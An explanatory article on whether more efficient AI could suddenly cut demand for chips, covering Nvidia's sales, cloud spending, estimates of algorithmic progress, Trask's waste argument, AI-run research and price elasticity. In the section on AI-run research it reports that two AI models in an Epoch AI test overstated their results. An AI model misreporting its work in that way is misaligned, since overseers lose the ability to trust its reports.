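# Could more efficient AI suddenly cut demand for chips and sink chip stocks?

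## What is the efficiency scenario, and what would have to happen?

In the efficiency scenario, AI developers find a way to do the same work with far less computing, the companies that buy AI chips decide they need fewer of them, and chip makers' share prices drop. AI would be cheaper to run and work as well as ever, and people might use it more than before. Chip makers' shares would still fall because investors had paid for years of fast-growing orders, and that growth would stop.

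AI methods keep getting more efficient, and chip buyers know it, so gradual improvement would not be enough to cut demand suddenly. That would take an efficiency shock, meaning an unexpected drop within months in the compute a task needs, large enough to change buyers' plans. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, and also the hardware capacity that supplies it.) Six things would have to happen.

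1. A new method cuts the compute per task by a large factor. The comparison only makes sense at a fixed capability level, such as a given score on a given benchmark. A cheaper model that does worse work proves little.
2. The method spreads quickly. If one laboratory keeps it secret, that laboratory gets an advantage and everybody else goes on buying chips as before.
3. Use does not grow enough to absorb the saving. If compute per task falls to a tenth, use has to grow tenfold to keep the same chips busy. If it only triples, seven chips in ten stand idle.
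4. Buyers cut their chip orders, instead of keeping the spare capacity for later or spending it on bigger models.
5. Chip makers' sales fall short of what investors expected. Sales need not shrink for this to happen; slower growth can be enough.
6. Share prices fall.

Each later section tests one or more of these steps. All of them have to happen, so the scenario is less likely than any single step. As a made-up example, if each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have about a 26% chance.

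The steps need not happen in the order listed, though. Investors sell as soon as they expect buyers to cancel orders, so share prices can drop within hours of the news and recover later if the orders hold up, as chip stocks did after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Prices can fall briefly if enough investors believe the steps will happen, but a lasting fall requires the steps to actually happen.

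Some people think one large gain in AI efficiency could leave the industry with more chips than it can use, because software can improve abruptly and buyers have ordered chips far ahead. Skeptics expect that people will find so many new uses for cheaper AI that total spending on chips will rise, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox.

### Compute and the companies that supply it

Developers need compute at two stages. Training builds a model, and a large training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so the compute it takes grows with the number of users and the length and difficulty of their requests. A saving at either stage could set off the scenario, but a laboratory can put training savings straight into a larger model, while a company that needs less compute per request has to find more requests to use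 what it saves.

Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI calculation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market. AMD sells a competing line, and Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator spends much of its time fetching data, so manufacturers package it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive memory made by three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Data centres also buy flash memory, which stores data long term, but a method that reduces calculation does not necessarily reduce the need for storage.

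Nvidia designs its chips and has them made mainly by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon, which pay mainly out of their own cash flow. The next largest are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow the money to buy them. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from both groups. If a laboratory suddenly needs less compute, the drop in demand affects these cloud companies before it affects Nvidia.

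Some companies play more than one role. Google Cloud is among the customers already receiving Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google also sells its own TPU systems. GPU makers often guarantee a minimum resale value for the chips that borrowers pledge as collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. An efficiency shock would probably lower the resale value of GPUs too, and the guarantees would pass part of that loss back to the GPU makers.

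### Why a share price depends on profits years ahead

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Its price therefore depends on what investors expect those profits to be, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If two companies each earned $10 billion last year, but investors expect one to keep earning that amount and the other to double its profit twice, they will pay much more for the second. If they then stop expecting that growth, the second company's price will fall towards the first's, even though its profit has not yet fallen.

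Growth is "priced in" when a stock's price already reflects the growth investors expect. Expectations for Nvidia are high. The company told investors in November that it expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If revenue stayed level that year, it would be 43% below the outlook. So for the scenario to play out, buyers would only have to buy the same amount next year as they did this year.

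### The size of the market

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%, and had grown 110% in a year. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $430 billion. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding any sales of data-centre compute to China. That quarter has an extra week, which slightly inflates the growth.

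The breakdown by customer helps identify who would have to change their plans. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that includes AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, and sales to that group had nearly tripled in a year. Among them are the neoclouds, the customers with the most debt and the least room for error.

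Nvidia has also made commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. At a gross margin of about 75%, the goods it sold in the October quarter cost roughly $29 billion to produce, so the commitments equal about thirteen quarters of production at that rate. Nvidia has plainly sized them for much higher sales, and they would hurt the company if that growth didn't arrive.

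Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, is the figure to watch on the buyers' side. *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally (Fitzgerald, 2026), reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Meta buys on a similar scale to the others, but largely for its own services.

| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
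| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and have told investors to expect more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

Not all of this money goes on chips. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. Nvidia's $60.1 billion from hyperscalers is very roughly two-sevenths of what the four companies spent, though the quarters do not quite line up and Nvidia's category may include other customers.

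Fitzgerald's tally includes one fact that makes the six steps more likely and another that makes them less likely. Over the past twelve months the four companies had $62 billion left after their investments, 70% less than a year before, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the latest quarter. Companies in that position have a strong reason to pocket any savings on compute. But existing contracts limit how quickly they can cut spending. Google alone reports $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering infrastructure, inventory, energy and other items, and it could not get out of those within a month.

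Meta, one of the largest chip buyers, told investors that it expects to make its AI model, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within the next year, and that it thinks several more years of quick improvement are highly likely. Some of that gain may come from newer chips rather than better methods. In the same results, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion, so it is ordering more hardware even though it expects the gain. An efficiency gain would have to be larger or faster than buyers like Meta already plan for to count as a shock.

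Chip makers now also make up a large share of ordinary savers' portfolios. *Choppy Chips* (Didio, 2026), written for the index provider S&P Dow Jones Indices, puts semiconductor companies at 19% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on 30 June 2026, up from 4% at the end of 2019. In South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, their weight in the S&P Korea BMI rose from 6% to 29% over the same period. The investment research firm Hedgeye put chip stocks at about 14% of US market value in late October, double their share at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks now make up 14% of U.S. market cap* (2026). Hedgeye's figure covers the whole US market rather than only the S&P 500. Chip stocks had reached their record high eight days before Didio's date, so their weight in the S&P 500 is probably lower now.

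### Three other ways chip stocks could fall

Chip stocks can fall for many reasons, and people often run three of them together with the efficiency scenario.

AI might fail to earn enough money. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that revenue from AI software funds data-centre budgets, which turn into orders for processors and memory. On 4 December 2026 the PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of chip stocks, lost 6.4% after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, almost 20% below the company's internal target. The European Central Bank similarly cautions in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI companies' valuations rest on very ambitious earnings forecasts, and that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. In this scenario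 customers do not want AI enough, at its price, to pay for the hardware, whereas in the efficiency scenario they may want it more than ever.

An AI laboratory's revenue can stall because customers have stopped sending more requests, or because they send many more and pay much less for each. The two cases can look alike for a while in revenue figures. To tell them apart, one would need to know how much work the models are doing and how much compute it takes.

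Rival chips, such as the TPUs Google sells, might take market share from Nvidia. A customer that switches to TPUs still needs about as much compute, so TSMC still makes chips and the memory companies still sell HBM. Nvidia's shareholders would lose, and other chip makers' shareholders might gain. An efficiency shock would reduce orders for both Nvidia and its rivals, so a fall in Nvidia's shares alone is weak evidence of one.

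Governments or AI labs might also slow AI development through export controls, regulation or an agreed pause. This could cut chip orders as suddenly as a more efficient method could, and Nvidia's decision to leave China out of its forecast shows that politics can already close a large market to it. Unlike an efficiency gain, though, a slowdown of this kind would not reduce the compute each task needs. Buyers would order less because of limits on what they may build or sell, and orders could return once those limits were lifted.

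Chip stocks can fall sharply without a fall in chip sales, as the recent market shows. At its close on 4 December, the chip index was about 36% below its record of 22 June, although Nvidia's revenue was doubling year on year during that period. International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) linked the mid-November drop to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, weaker forecasts for spending on accelerators, legal claims against memory makers and high bond yields. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) added SEC scrutiny of Nvidia's accounting and new US export curbs. Neither mentioned efficiency gains. An efficiency shock now would also hit prices that already reflect less optimism than they did in June.

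## How fast does the computing needed for a given ability fall, and can it fall in a jump?

Chip buyers already expect rapid gains in AI efficiency. Most researchers who have tried to measure these gains think the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level falls by a factor of two to ten each year. Sudden larger gains are possible, but the benefits of the best-documented one, the invention of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), built up over years and were largest for the developers with the most chips.

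### How researchers measure it

Researchers pick a capability level and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it as new models come out. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ calculations one year to 2 × 10²³ the next, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold.

Anson Ho reviewed these measurements in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho describes two methods that researchers there and elsewhere use. Some plot the models that needed the least compute to reach a given ability and read the yearly rate of decline off the slope. Others write a formula linking capability, compute and release date, and fit it to many models at once.

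Both methods rely on little data. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they used, and models soon score near the top of any benchmark, after which it is no use for comparing newer ones. With only a few points, the slopes can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year. Ho's formula also assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower.

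### What the estimates come to

Most later work starts from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, it fell 22,000-fold in total. With updated data, the 95% range for the yearly fall is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

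The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, reports that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of two to six each year. It takes that range from a 2024 study rather than a new measurement.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale, so that models can still be compared when individual benchmarks become too easy to tell them apart. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

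To separate better methods from more compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds. The researchers subtracted the part that compute explains from the progress of leading models and attributed the rest to better methods, which came to about sixfold a year. Using only the models with the best methods at each date gave ninefold. The estimate depends heavily on the family. Llama 2 implies fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure.

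Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, counting gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a raw model into a useful one. He admits the figure might change from one day to the next. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how much less computing later models need to match an existing level of ability. Its figure of 60 comes from giving more weight to some capability levels than others, and the middle value across levels is only 16.

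The most recent estimate is among the lowest. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate for inference with three for training and estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

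| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Training, catching up with an existing level | 16× or 60× | |
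| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Inference and training, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals and Ho's 2026 range is an 80% interval, but they give a rough way to judge whether a gain is unusually large. Efficiency rises about 1.3-fold in three months at a rate of threefold a year, and about 1.8-fold at tenfold a year. Halving compute per task in a quarter would therefore only slightly exceed the fast end of ordinary progress. A gain would probably have to be several times larger to upset buyers' plans.

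### The falling price of running a model

Outsiders usually can't see how much compute a model uses per request, so researchers study prices instead.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three benchmarks, in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering, at the prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

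Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition squeezing providers' margins, rather than from better methods. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no provider can charge much more than the computing costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, in line with the 2024 figure for training.

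Other estimates of how fast prices fall are far higher. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Earlier studies of this kind usually measured the price per token (a word or a piece of one), but newer models often produce many more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running the whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens.

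Even by their method, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. New abilities start out expensive and get cheap quickly, so news that an ability costs 30 times less than it did a year ago may reflect a normal rate of decline.

A sudden price cut can also happen without any new method. In one range of scores, the researchers saw prices drop abruptly for closed models, which only their owners can offer, but not for open models. They suspect competition caused the drop. This matters to chip makers because a provider that halves its price by giving up profit still needs just as many chips to do the same work.

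Prices for a fixed level of ability also leave out the newest and best models. Running those costs three to eighteen times more each year, because they are bigger and reason for longer.

A chip's raw speed is an imperfect guide to how much work it can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

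### Steady drift or rare jumps?

A smooth yearly rate might come from hundreds of small improvements, or from a few huge ones that look smooth when averaged over a decade. In the second case, another huge one could arrive at any time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold saving.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. With most of the older components, it needed less than twice as much. They also compared the full modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant type of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer compares each word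 directly with all the words before it.

Together, the changes cut the computing needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including outside estimates for improvements the team didn't test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold. That is still roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

To explain the gap, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers then extended the two curves to much larger training runs and estimated that the Transformer's advantage was 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

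A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added 3.7-fold by 2023, and everything else added 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because savings multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure the Transformer alone makes up 72% of the gain. They describe progress as "punctuated", with long stretches of refinement between rare changes of design.

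These totals rest on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ calculations while the conclusions extend to around 10²³, so a small error in the slope would change the totals a lot. He also thinks scale can't explain all the progress, because models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He credits much of that improvement to better data, on which laboratories now spend billions. Gains from data would tend to come gradually, since they depend on many separate datasets.

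If the extrapolation is roughly right, big jumps do happen, but not the kind that chip investors fear. The Transformer saved little compute at small scale and a great deal at large scale, so a developer got the most out of it by buying more chips. Inventions like this are also hard to spot early, because researchers need a lot of compute to notice that an idea that looks mediocre in a small test does very well in a large one.

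The same result makes some of the measured yearly progress less useful for forecasting than it sounds. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, a more efficient version of the design, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. Laboratories stopped using LSTMs years ago, so a chip buyer who used the LSTM comparison to forecast next year's savings would be counting savings it already has.

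Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were probably the biggest jump in ability since the Transformer. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that on some benchmarks they brought as much improvement as using about ten times the pre-training compute. But these models also use much more compute per request, so chip makers had good reason to welcome them.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration. In the real data, they found that leading models began to improve 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. Their detector is useful, but it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on artificial data with no acceleration.

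### Four ways to save compute

The savings that might cut chip orders come mostly from four kinds of methods. Some reduce calculation, some reduce memory use, and some increase one to reduce the other.

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for every token it produces. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component scores them and sends each token to only a few. If each token uses 2 of 64 equal experts, those layers need about a thirty-second of the calculation that using all 64 would take. The chips still have to hold all 64 in memory, because the next token may need different ones. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind much of the excitement about cheap AI, is a mixture-of-experts model.

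Leaving most experts idle saves much less than 32-fold, because a model that uses a thirty-second of its parameters performs worse than one of the same size that uses them all. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of about twofold for the training gain at equal performance.

**Fewer bits per number.** Developers can round a model's parameters after training, which is called quantization. With 4 bits instead of 16, each number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one and keeps a scaling factor for each group of parameters to convert them back. A model with 100 billion parameters then takes 50 gigabytes instead of 200, and the chip has a quarter as much data to fetch. Calculations also run faster if the chip has circuits for short numbers. With too few bits, the rounding errors make the answers worse. TurboQuant, a method from Google, similarly rounds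 the results a model stores as it works.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If it stored nothing, a model that read a 100,000-token document and wrote a 1,000-token answer would have to process about 100 million tokens. Instead, the model calculates a set of numbers for each token once and stores them in a key-value cache, which cuts the total to about 101,000. Providers can also keep the cache for the next request that starts with the same document. But the cache takes up memory, and it grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

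**Training small models on large ones' output.** In distillation, a developer collects answers from a large "teacher" model and trains a small "student" to imitate them. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters. It needed about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The student also uses less computation and memory on every request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation can't push the best models further by itself because it needs a teacher that already has the ability. But it can spread an ability quickly, even from closed models.

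| Method | Spares calculation? | Spares memory? | Works on a model that already exists? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Little; all experts stay in memory | No, the developer has to train a new one |
| Fewer bits | Partly, depending on the chip | Yes | Yes |
| Reusing calculation | Yes | No, it uses more | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | The developer has to train a student |

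The last column matters a lot for speed. A provider can round the parameters of an existing model or improve its cache within days. A new architecture needs a new training run, which takes weeks or months for a leading model, plus time for testing. The methods that providers can install fastest also have clear limits. Providers can't store a number in less than some fraction of a bit, and they can't save any more on a calculation that the model already skips.

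### Is most GPU demand waste?

AI researcher Andrew Trask makes the boldest case for a jump in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. He thinks almost all the computing AI now uses is unnecessary, and that the amount needed could fall by a factor of 100,000 or more as quickly as software can be updated.

Trask argues that competition has led laboratories to keep buying more computing without noticing how much they waste. A laboratory that could train a model for $10 million in eight months or $100 million in three would sensibly spend the $100 million, because being first attracts customers, staff and investors. If next year's method gets the same result for a tenth of the cost, he reasons, then 90% of this year's spending was waste. Now that computing is scarce, laboratories have started looking for that waste. A software fix spreads much faster than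 a new chip, because a company can install it the day after somebody invents it.

He then estimates how much computing is still wasted by comparing a model to someone looking up the rules of chess in a library. A dense model like OpenAI's GPT-3 is like a reader who goes through every book to produce one word, then through all of them again for the next. A mixture of experts is like a reader who goes through only one section. A better design would pick one book, and a still better one would pick the right page. From the number of books in an average American library and the number in the world, he estimates that going from sections to books might cut computing by a factor of 1,933 to 2.6 million, and going from books to pages by a further factor of 100 to 300.

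His final sum uses three factors:

- Models that activate only the relevant parts: 4,000-fold to 39-million-fold.
- Models without the spare parameters that help them learn: 10-fold to 40-fold.
- No more routine retraining, once the industry has a small reusable "cognitive core" for reasoning that looks facts up elsewhere. He puts training at five-sevenths of a leading laboratory's compute, so inference, the remaining two-sevenths, is all that would be left.

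Multiplying the low figures gives 4,000 × 10 × 3.5 = 140,000, and the high ones give 39 million × 40 × 3.5 = 5.46 billion.

One of several problems with this is that multiplying the two savings counts much of the reduction in computing twice. A spare parameter is mostly one that the task doesn't need, so removing spare parameters and switching off irrelevant ones would largely save the same calculations. In the experiments on the Transformer, multiplying the individual savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. Those experiments combined a handful of modest improvements, while Trask's factors are far larger and mostly untested.

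The sparsity factor, which accounts for nearly all of his estimate, comes from counting books. His two library steps multiply to between about 190,000 and 780 million, and he doesn't show how he gets from there to the range he uses. More importantly, a neural network may not be able to sort its knowledge the way a library does. A model needs grammar, common sense and reasoning for almost every token, whatever the topic, and one parameter can contribute to many abilities.

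The evidence on mixture of experts also casts doubt on large further savings from dividing models more finely, from sections to books to pages. Trask credits DeepSeek with the first 25- to 50-fold saving, but the estimated saving at equal performance is about twofold. In their study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues find that dense models remain the better value at low accuracy, and suggest that each expert needs some minimum size to be useful. If they are right, finer division would stop helping long before it reached pages.

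Some of the waste Trask describes had probably also disappeared before he wrote. In his story, a librarian rereads a 500-page document for every word of the answer, but Trask concedes that GPT-3 probably used a key-value cache, which avoids this rereading.

Measured progress is fast, but much slower than he envisions. At tenfold a year, the industry would need just over five years to reach a 140,000-fold saving, and at threefold nearly eleven. His claim that better software alone saves about 86% a year implies a sevenfold gain each year, more than double what the price study attributes to better methods. The savings he expects to be largest, from new sparse designs and a cognitive core, would require a new training run.

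Trask also treats GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as a sign that laboratories have begun to put efficiency ahead of scale. Epoch AI's researchers had a simpler explanation, listed in *AI software progress*, that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute.

Trask presents his estimate as intuition and says that libraries can give an order of magnitude at best. His point about incentives holds up better than his numbers. Companies in a race do pass up savings, though nobody knows how many. The weak support for a million-fold gain doesn't rule out a tenfold one.

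### Could AI-run research bring a jump?

The pace at which people find new methods could change if AI did the searching. The best direct test so far is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each model ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, and neither fully solved the task.

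*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the essay, agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to check, but in much of AI research, success isn't easy to check.

Efficiency, however, is one of the easiest things in AI to check, because a test can show whether a program runs faster with the same output. So AI may do better here than in research generally, and there are signs of it. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI system beat the best human versions of one GPU program by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task called its work "legit" but thought its strategy resembled that of the best people, only better executed. For comparison, the Muon training method, a deep contribution from humans, cut the time for a small training run by 21%. A company can collect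 many gains of this size in a year, but it would take about thirteen successive 20% savings in compute per task to reach an eighteenfold reduction.

AI also does much of the routine work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It added that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, hadn't happened yet.

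Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

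The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can speed up releases without changing the long-run trend. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on figures, while the November one rests on an interview. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also reports that the official safety document for Gemini 4 Argon lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

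If AI does take over the research, more efficient models would mean more automated researchers on the same chips, who would find further savings, and so on. Tadepalli works out when such a loop would sustain itself. He divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort at the laboratories, which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress speeds up if this figure is above two, because the same chips can then do the next doubling of research in less time. Below two, each doubling takes longer than the last.

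So the loop is at the threshold of sustaining itself. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He says the 49% isn't a probability, and he leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. That is a big omission if the Transformer is a guide, since its gains depended on larger training runs. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell adds in a July 2026 report that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which could hold them back.

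Ho takes the limits on compute seriously but still thinks a jump is possible. If AI research became automated, he would put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at roughly 15%. That gain is close to the low end of Trask's estimate, and automated research is a more believable route to it than a better-organized library. But automated researchers would run on accelerators, and a laboratory that had them would have little reason to leave any of its accelerators idle.

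## When AI needs less computing per task, does total spending on chips rise or fall?

Total spending on chips can rise or fall. An efficiency gain makes each task cheaper, so people give AI more tasks, and spending rises only if the extra tasks use more compute than the gain saved. This depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price. Spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. The best estimates for language models are close to one over days or weeks, and the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Over several years the response may be much larger, but it is also much harder to measure.

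### The basic calculation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, counted as the number of tasks a model completes with one unit of compute, and let p be the price of that unit. A task then costs p/A. If the elasticity is e at every price, the number of tasks people want is proportional to (p/A)⁻ᵉ, which is the same as p⁻ᵉ × Aᵉ. Each task takes 1/A units of compute, so dividing the number of tasks by A gives the compute they need:

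compute demanded ∝ p⁻ᵉ × Aᵉ⁻¹

If AI becomes A times more efficient, each task needs 1/A as much compute. Tasks also become cheaper, so use grows by a factor of Aᵉ, where e is the elasticity of demand. When e is exactly one, the two effects cancel out and total compute stays the same.

Suppose a new method makes models ten times as efficient and the price of compute stays the same.

| Elasticity (e) | Use of AI | Compute demanded |
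| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times the old level |

Spending on compute changes by the same factor as the amount of compute used, since the price of compute, p, is fixed. Small differences in elasticity matter a lot near the middle of the table. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts spending by 21% at an elasticity of 0.9 but raises it by 26% at 1.1.

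A sudden efficiency gain would break some of the assumptions behind these figures, including the fixed price of compute. The number of chips in service would barely change in the first few months, so their rental price would have to adjust until demand matched the available compute. Solving the formula for p with compute held constant shows that a tenfold gain would cut the rental price to a tenth at an elasticity of 0.5 and slightly more than double it at 1.5. In the first case, chip owners would lose 90% of their rental income even if every chip stayed busy.

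The market is starting from a shortage, though. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In August, the venture investor Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud GPUs had sold out. While customers are waiting for compute, any that a new method frees goes to them first, so rental prices may not fall as far as they would if supply already met demand.

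The formula also assumes that the price of a task falls as fast as the compute it needs, which is true if sellers charge a fixed percentage on top of their computing costs. But if compute makes up only half of what a customer pays, and the other half, for staff and software, doesn't change, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the price by only 45%. Use would still have to grow tenfold to keep chip spending from falling, which takes an elasticity of about 3.9 instead of one. The assumption is close to right for developers who pay by the request, but far off for a hospital that has to check every answer and retrain its staff.

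Finally, companies need time to reorganize around cheaper AI, for example by redesigning customer service. If the elasticity were 0.6 in the first year and 1.3 after they had reorganized, a tenfold efficiency gain would first cut compute demand to 40% of its original level, then eventually raise it to twice the original level. Predictions of a glut and of a boom could therefore both be right, at different times.

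### Coal, cars and water

The idea that efficiency can raise consumption goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Steam engines had become more fuel-efficient, yet Britain was burning more coal. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) explain that cheaper steam power lowered the cost of factory goods, textiles and transport, so people bought more of them, and meeting the extra demand took more coal than the better engines saved.

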